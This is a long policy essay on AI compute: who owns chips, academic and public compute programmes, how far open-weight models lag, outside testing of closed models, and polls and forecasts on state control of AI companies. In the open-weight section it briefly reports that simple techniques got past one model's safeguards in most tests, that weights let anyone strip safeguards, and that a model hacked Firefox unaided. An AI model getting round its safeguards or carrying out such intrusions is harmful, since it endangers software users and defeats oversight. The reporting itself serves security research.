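In their June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the United States cannot build enough AI infrastructure on its own. Its power grid is short of capacity, local opposition is growing, and many foreign customers need or prefer computing close to home. The Gulf states can build quickly, but they have ties to China, and Iran has already attacked data centres there. Democratic allies could supply land, electricity and capital, and in return they would earn money and gain more say over how AI develops.

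The proposed "compute coalition" would be a loose network whose members would not pool their chips. They could review each other's investments faster, accept each other's safety tests and give each other preferential access to chips. The paper suggests a version of Biden's tiered export rule, perhaps negotiated with allies instead of imposed on them.

The paper's main evidence is a financial model of an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the model, a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The assumed time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The paper therefore recommends faster permits and grid connections over subsidies, and predicts that gigafactories will take much longer to come online than commercial sites.

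That criticism is fair if the goal is to have as many chips as possible in democracies. But a commercial site built quickly would not reserve any computing time for universities or small firms, and that reserved time is the main public benefit of a gigafactory. Governments could get both fast construction and reserved time by offering faster permits in exchange for a share of the compute.

Recent American policy also makes it harder to persuade other countries to join the coalition. Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies, now need licences for advanced chips. The June ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied to allies' citizens too. An ally that gave up its own plans in return for American chips and models would want a firmer guarantee than preferential treatment.

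### Few countries and new programmes

Only the United States and China have several developers at or near the frontier. Other governments have mostly not had to decide whether to stop a dangerous training run or take over a cluster, which may explain their relatively open policies better than principle does. The United Arab Emirates could become an exception if its campus opens at full size.

Official figures are also hard to compare. India counts chips available to rent, the EU counts chips that future bidders must install, and Britain's main promise is a multiple of its previous capacity. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish complete inventories of their clusters, and that a data centre's presence in a country does not prove that people there can afford to use it.

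The gigafactories will provide better evidence once they are full. Their operators will then have to choose between a commercial customer and a public research project that needs thousands of chips at once, and a "best efforts" commitment may give the project very little protection.

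## Measurements: who has compute and how researchers get it

The world's AI chips had the combined performance of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Europe's seven gigafactories, once complete, would add about 3% to that. A few American companies own most of the existing chips, and academics use very little of the total.

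### Counting chips from outside

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected public reports on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, including only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. Companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Five more years at those rates would make the ratio between them almost six times as large.

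About 75% of the dataset's computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China, similar to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's figures. But the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments usually announce their supercomputers, so companies' true share is probably above 80%. The error for China could be larger. If the dataset included 15% of the compute in every other country but only 7.5% of China's, correcting for that would raise China's share to 26% and lower America's to 65%. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

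Using customs records, which don't depend on finding data centres, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These records omit smuggled chips, but even a million smuggled H100s would add only about five percentage points to China's share of a world total of 20 million. Undiscovered data centres are therefore unlikely to explain the American lead. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

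Epoch AI's researchers measure individual sites from satellite pictures by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, then counting the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which their model converted into 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit implied almost exactly the same figure. They use the cooling figure to estimate how much power the computers draw, then divide that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

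Epoch AI's data center database began with 13 American sites in November 2025 and had 99 sites a year later. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database is most likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts, sites in places that don't put permits online, and standard Amazon buildings, whose cooling is hard to see from above. Epoch AI sets a lower minimum size for foreign sites to balance its coverage, but the database probably still makes compute look more American, and more concentrated in giant campuses, than it is.

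Many of these estimates come from one organisation, Epoch AI, where several of Pilz's co-authors also worked. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis has its own model but sells it to companies instead of publishing it. A regulator with the power to demand inventories could quickly check whether Epoch AI's estimates are right.

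### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The biggest users are a different group. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five frontier developers in December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
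| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's superintelligence laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Together they used about 6.1 million, less than a third of the May 2026 world total but a somewhat larger share of December's smaller total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta use many of their other chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. Cloud companies also rent chips to thousands of other customers.

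A licensing system for frontier foundries would therefore not cover most AI chips. A duty to rent out compute on equal terms could cover far more of them, even if it applied to only five companies. One of the five, Meta, has no cloud division and would have to create one first.

### What universities have

Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Typically, a researcher could use one to eight chips for days or weeks. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at three out of five or lower, and only 10% had access to H100s. The paper also found that researchers can make up for some missing hardware by training for longer. For example, a model with a billion weights that had originally needed 64 chips for three days could be retrained on four chips in 18 days.

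AI researchers were less pessimistic in an earlier survey. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questioned more than 400 of them in 2022 for *The Main Resource is the Human*, and they were more worried about finding talented people than about compute. They answered before the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT. Researchers without much compute also tend to choose research questions that don't need it, so asking them what they lack probably understates the problem.

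Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted the chips named in open research papers. Apple's chips were cited 998 times in 2026, more than twice AMD's 472, which suggests that many researchers run small models on ordinary Macs. The evidence is weak because a citation does not show how many chips a researcher used or for how long.

### The National AI Research Resource and the Genesis Mission

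In January 2023, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that would give American researchers compute, data and software. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years, about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of Abilene. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a much smaller pilot a year later. Lennart Heim, one of Pilz's co-authors, put the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as much as 3,800 H100s.

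Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a short proposal, and successful research projects usually get an allocation for a year. The pilot has supported several hundred projects. It depends partly on gifts that donors need not renew, including $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. In 2025 NSF invited bids for a permanent operations centre costing up to $35 million, which is enough to run a programme but not to buy a large cluster.

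The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has more powerful computers but a narrower purpose. President Trump's order of November 2025 told the department to link its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform and use it on problems in areas like fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Outside users must pass vetting and follow strict security rules. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

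NAIRR is closer to a public service, while the Genesis Mission treats shared compute as a strategic asset. Officials choose the problems Genesis works on, so a university group working on fusion has an obvious way to get access. A group studying whether chatbots deceive their users would probably do better with NAIRR.

### One public programme against one training run

The Energy Department already shares Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee that was the most powerful in Pilz and colleagues' data in 2022 and 2023. Up to 60% of its time goes to INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers in any field. Pilz and colleagues rate Frontier as equal to 14,566 H100s when both use 16-bit numbers, so INCITE can award about

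14,566 H100s × 8,760 hours × 60% ≈ 77 million H100-hours a year.

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. A plausible run for late 2026 would use half of Abilene for 100 days:

500,000 H100s × 2,400 hours = 1.2 billion H100-hours.

A year of INCITE time on Frontier would therefore supply about 6% of the compute for one frontier training run. The real figure is nearer 3%, because developers now mostly train with 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed but don't help Frontier's older chips. In addition, most INCITE projects simulate physical systems rather than train AI models. The NAIRR pilot's initial capacity comes to about 33 million H100-hours a year, or slightly under 3% of the same run.

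Newer machines could change this. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle. It would match about 230,000 H100s, and 60% of its time for a year would be almost exactly enough for one run of this size. How much of it outsiders can use will depend on the department's terms with the companies that help pay for it.

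Each project gets only part of a programme's compute, so the next table shows what a researcher could do with an award of 50,000 H100-hours, worth $100,000 at $2 an hour. It again assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100.

| Type of work | Example | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a 70-billion-weight model on another billion tokens | 300 |
| Interpretability | Record what happens inside that model as it reads 10 billion tokens | 1,000 |
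| Evaluation | Run a 2.8-trillion-weight model continuously for a month | 29,000 |
| Training from scratch | Train a 7-billion-weight model on 1.7 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| Frontier training | Half of Abilene for 100 days | 1,200,000,000 |

According to the investor Tunguz, the evaluation example is the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so a researcher would need five servers with eight chips each. Fully retraining it would take about 16 bytes per weight and 560 chips, which would use up the award in less than four days. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights need less compute.

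An award like this is therefore enough for serious work on existing models, but not for studying how a frontier model changes during training, which requires saved copies of the model that only the foundries have.

Governments can do more by concentrating their compute on one project. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 4.4 million H100-hours, as much as nearly 90 of the awards in the table.

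### Who sets the rules for shared compute

Scientists who use public compute seldom govern it. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes using compute from governing it, with a taxonomy based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how farmers and fishers manage shared water and fish stocks. The taxonomy sorts arrangements by what people share (data, compute, models, knowledge or energy) and by eight features of lasting commons, such as clear membership, monitoring and graduated penalties.

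The most relevant feature here is collective choice, meaning that the people affected by the rules can help change them. Garrido-Merchán lists NAIRR and the EU's supercomputers as pooled public compute but judges that public compute initiatives are weak on collective choice. A NAIRR applicant can win a year of computing time but has no vote on who is eligible or which subjects come first. If NSF copied the Genesis Mission's priorities, users could object but would have no vote on the change.

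Some university clusters come closer to a commons. Research groups buy servers for a shared machine, get priority on those servers, and let others use them when they are idle. If the groups also write the rules together, the cluster meets Garrido-Merchán's definition of a commons. BigScience, an international collaboration that built an open language model, was a hybrid because its members governed the model but a public grant provided the supercomputer time.

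It would be very hard to run a frontier cluster this way. Compute is easy to meter and withhold, and someone has to invest tens of billions of dollars before there is anything to share. Giving researchers seats on the committee that allocates time on a public machine is more realistic and would cost almost nothing.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most researchers depend on models that someone else has trained. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates how far the best downloadable (open-weight) models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first had the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

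These figures depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months, partly because of timing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it in October with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The subject probably matters more. On a general index, a model can make up for weak hacking with strong mathematics, which it can't do on a cyber index. Closed models also made an unusually big leap in cybersecurity in April 2026, so developers of open-weight models had more catching up to do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen.

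The measured lag can depend on the test, even within one subject. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier version, was about four months behind on narrow cyber tasks but seven on longer simulated attacks. Across many subjects, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, which can make the lag look shorter, so three months is probably near the bottom of the plausible range.

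For everyday work, an open-weight model is often a good substitute for a closed one. Mozilla concludes that both can handle tasks that take a person up to eight hours, and that open-weight models reach the longer ones about four months after closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average. With an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, a foundry cannot cut customers off as Anthropic did Windsurf, and an American export order cannot disable a copy they already have.

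Security researchers gain even more. In an offline test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI didn't need anyone's permission to do this, and a criminal wouldn't either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques that failed against Claude got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but whatever their tests found, anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

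Their article also shows how much defenders can do during a lag of a few months. Trusted defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable model became available to everyone about five months later.

Downloading a model does not reveal how its developer made it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none fully disclosed how its training data was put together. An academic can inspect such a model's internals but often cannot trace a behaviour back to the text that caused it.

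### Testing closed models

Outsiders who want to know whether a closed model's safeguards work, such as Claude's, have to test that model, because they can't learn this by studying an open model such as Kimi. They usually have to use the same paid interface as other customers. The main foundries' standard terms forbid reverse engineering, bypassing safeguards, and using a model's answers to build a competitor. A careful safety test may involve at least one of these.

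In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. Without such a promise, a company can close the account of a researcher about to publish an embarrassing result. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

AI companies offer researchers modest amounts of free access, for purposes the companies choose. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of credits per project, about what Epoch AI spent on a single version of Firefox. For the NAIRR pilot, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million of credits for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate.

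The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a right of access. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators "adequate" free access, including access to model versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to take legal action over good-faith testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Under the code, each developer decides how many evaluators are enough and publishes its criteria for choosing them.

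Even on these terms, evaluators mostly see a model's answers and some of its reasoning. They do not get the weights, so the interpretability work that takes 1,000 H100-hours on an open-weight model is impossible on a closed one, whatever their budget, unless the foundry gives them access.

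## Polls, forecasts and crisis exercises

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 89% of US adults wanted companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Foundries now allow outside testing only on their own terms. Verasight polled 1,690 people on 18 and 19 June, less than a week after the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. But answers about state power over AI depend a lot on the wording of the question, and what voters want can be quite different from what forecasters expect.

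### Polls on licensing

In the same survey, 81% supported giving the federal government "authority to block the release of an AI system" if it was found to pose a risk. A few questions later, only 49% of the same respondents thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies.

Most of the drop came from the answer "I'm not sure", which only the second question offered and 35% chose. Among those who picked a side in the second question, 77% picked the government, close to the original 81%. The first question also described a system already found to be risky, which few people would want on sale. Americans seem to lean towards a government veto, but about a third have no firm opinion. More than half said they knew too little about the government's dispute with Anthropic to say which side they trusted to judge the model's safety.

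An AI Policy Institute poll, covered in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that 68% would support a "formal review process" before companies could widely release the most advanced models. Support was 64% among Republicans and 76% among Democrats. The quoted wording doesn't specify what happens to a model that does badly in the review, so someone who said yes might want a licensing requirement, or only a test like the one in the Secure AI Act, which a developer can fail and still launch.

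Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52% of voters consider Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% big government. In 2019, 58% chose big government and 35% Big Tech. Yet when Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, who has made most of the interventions since then.

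National security professionals are cautious too. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners between April and July. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, paid for the survey. Among the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted some regulatory standard, but they split three ways over whether it should be federal, sector by sector or a mixture. Of all the practitioners, 52% would make AI mass surveillance a red line, even though leaders of their profession threatened Anthropic for insisting on something similar. This was the least popular red line on the list.

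### Polls on ownership and utilities

Verasight (2026) also asked about Senator Sanders's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". It told half the sample that the idea came from Sanders and the other half that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when told the idea was Sanders's, 48% of Republicans supported it.

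This question had no "not sure" option either. In July, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reported a survey in which 1,000 adults could tick any of seven policies they would ask for. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. The two policies are different, but both would send AI profits to the public. People agree to such an idea more easily when a pollster proposes it than when they have to pick it from a list. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

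In an older poll, from August 2025, when the government was taking its share of Intel, 62% of respondents told PUP Research that the government "should have a stake" in national security companies that receive taxpayer support, according to The Washington Times (2025). That question was not about AI. None of these pollsters asked whether officials should run a foundry or choose its customers, so the results are better evidence of support for sharing the profits than for nationalisation.

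The best polling figure on utilities is from October 2023. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), which favours utility-style rules, found that 76% of Americans agreed that big tech companies should be regulated as public utilities, including 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the same about compute or AI models in 2025 or 2026. It is also unclear what respondents were agreeing to, since "public utility" might suggest low prices, a duty to serve or public ownership.

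### Polls on data centres

The apparent sharp rise in opposition to nearby data centres in the spring of 2026 may be due to differences in the answer options that polls offered. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US citizens from 17 February to 20 March and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In June, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reported an Economist/YouGov poll with 60% opposed and 24% in favour. Among people who took a side, opposition was 70% in the first poll and 71% in the second.

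People support putting conditions on data centre construction much more than slowing or stopping it. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested a statement for each approach. The statement in favour of building data centres in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies "pay their fair share" had a net score of +44. The statement proposing to "slow or stop the rampant construction of data centers" scored only +4, even though it listed several reasons to dislike them. These results suggest that rules like Ohio's tariff would have more public support than a national moratorium.

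These questions are about electricity bills and neighbourhoods. A voter who wants Oracle to pay for its own power lines may have no view on whether Oracle should have to rent chips to a university.

### Forecasts of restrictions on release

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

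Two days after the survey closed, the US government banned foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban did not meet the forecast's criteria because Anthropic had already released the models. The limit on GPT-5.6 came before general release, but OpenAI accepted it as a request, and the institute said it would watch whether that case met the criteria. The government could therefore keep intervening as it did in June without the forecast coming true.

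Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) is closer to licensing, as it concerns a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Eighteen forecasters put the chance at 10% in June 2025, well before the events of 2026.

### Forecasts of state control

Several platforms take forecasts on a stronger measure, government control of an AI company. Kalshi users bet real money on whether the US government will have "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* (2026). The deadline in Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is a year earlier.

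Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has questions about individual companies. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* defines control as having or exercising "direct managerial authority". That control must be dominant but need not be complete. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* would also count a power to override the company's board on core business decisions.

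| Who the government would control | Deadline | Latest probability found | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI company or project (Kalshi) | Before 2030 | 40%, June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| Any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 23%, June 2026 | 82 forecasters in November 2025 |
| OpenAI or its major technologies (Manifold) | Before 2030 | 21%, February 2026 | 88 traders |
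| Anthropic (Manifold) | End of 2027 | 14%, April 2026 | 4 traders |

The Kalshi figure comes from Octagon AI (2026), and the newer Metaculus figure from a list of related questions on Metaculus. The extra year explains only part of the gap between them. If the risk were the same every year, 23% before 2029 would become about 31% before 2030. Kalshi's price fell by nine points on 16 April and rose by nine two days later, for no obvious reason. With 419 contracts that each pay out $1, a few hundred dollars could have moved it.

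Definitions affect forecasts as much as wording affects polls. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning majority ownership, from a "soft" kind that can include federal licensing of large training runs. In June 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of at least one frontier company being nationalised by 2030 at 78% for the soft kind and 47% for the hard kind. There were only eight traders, and their 47% looks far too high next to the 20% Metaculus gave that November for control, which is a lower bar than majority ownership.

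None of these platforms seems to have a question about a duty to serve, equal treatment of customers or a cap on the price of compute. A low probability of state control does not imply a high probability of utility regulation, because the government could also leave the companies mostly alone.

### A workshop on a government-led project

The most careful forecast of state control comes from a three-hour workshop in 2025, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes research on better algorithms ten times faster. They assumed that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035.

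The government counted as leading the project only if it decided "whether and when to start/stop developing the AI model" and also acquired the finished model for its own use. The average estimate for a government-led project was 34%, divided among five forms.

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One private laboratory agrees to a government contract | 9% |
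| A government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| A private laboratory starts and a government one finishes (nationalisation) | 4% |
| The government legally compels one private laboratory | 3% |

The participants considered cooperation about twice as likely as the other three forms combined. They also gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it, which works out to an overall chance of about 16%.

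The other 66% could still include heavy regulation, because the definition excludes a president who can halt any training run but never does, and a law that makes companies hand over copies of militarily important models. A foundry could be subject to the Secure AI Act, with its weights at the NSA, and still count as purely private.

The participants also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations, sorted into overlapping groups. The government had led 23% of past AI developments but 78% of megaprojects, defined as those costing more than 0.1% of GDP. Abilene costs roughly that much and is private, which suggests that the megaproject pattern may not hold for AI. Giving the groups equal weight produced a 59% chance of a government-led project. The participants' estimates were well below that, averaging 40% among experts and 28% among forecasters, and the average 90% confidence interval ran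 from 11% to 61%. Three hours of evidence and discussion barely changed their first estimates.

### The forecasters' record

It is unclear whether the forecasters' 28% or the experts' 40% deserves more trust. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* notes that superforecasters have made better predictions than subject-matter experts over periods of a year, but that evidence of their accuracy over longer periods is limited. The workshop's question runs to 2035. The method, in which participants make private estimates and then revise them after a discussion, is also too new to have a long-run record.

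Someone who could predict the pace of AI progress still would not know how the government would respond. Fast progress could frighten officials into acting sooner. It could also leave them too little time, which was one of the workshop participants' main reasons for doubting a government-led project.

### *AI 2027* and its role-playing games

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, AI begins to automate AI research in 2027, which sets off an explosion in capabilities and an arms race with China (ChristianWilliams, 2025, *Forecast AI 2027*). The US government partners closely with the leading American developer and gains control over its key training and deployment decisions.

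The scenario then splits into two endings. In the more hopeful one, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the trailing companies' compute to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The leader remains a company, but its American competitors can no longer train frontier models. This arrangement resembles the workshop's consortium and would make it very hard for anyone else to rent a large cluster.

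Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company, the Chinese leadership or the AI itself. In each round, the players say what their characters would do over the next few months, and the organisers work out the consequences. A writer for Understanding AI joined one of Kokotajlo's exercises around the time of an AI conference in Berkeley, where many people expected very powerful AI soon.

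*AI 2027* does not report how often players chose state control. Even a high count would mostly reflect what the players already believed. The scenario assumes the explosion in capabilities that would make a takeover tempting, and people who join such a game are unusually likely to find it plausible. Players can also announce a takeover without winning in court or finding more than $900 billion to compensate Anthropic's investors.

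In the scenario, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and brings its best researchers into a single collective. In reality, several Chinese developers were still competing with each other in December 2026, and some were publishing their models' weights.

The scenario may also have influenced what forecasters were asked. Metaculus launched a set of questions based on *AI 2027* in June 2025, and its questions about government control and a formal veto opened the same week. No equally famous scenario has Congress turning cloud companies into common carriers, which may partly explain why the platforms have many questions about seizure and apparently none about a duty to serve.
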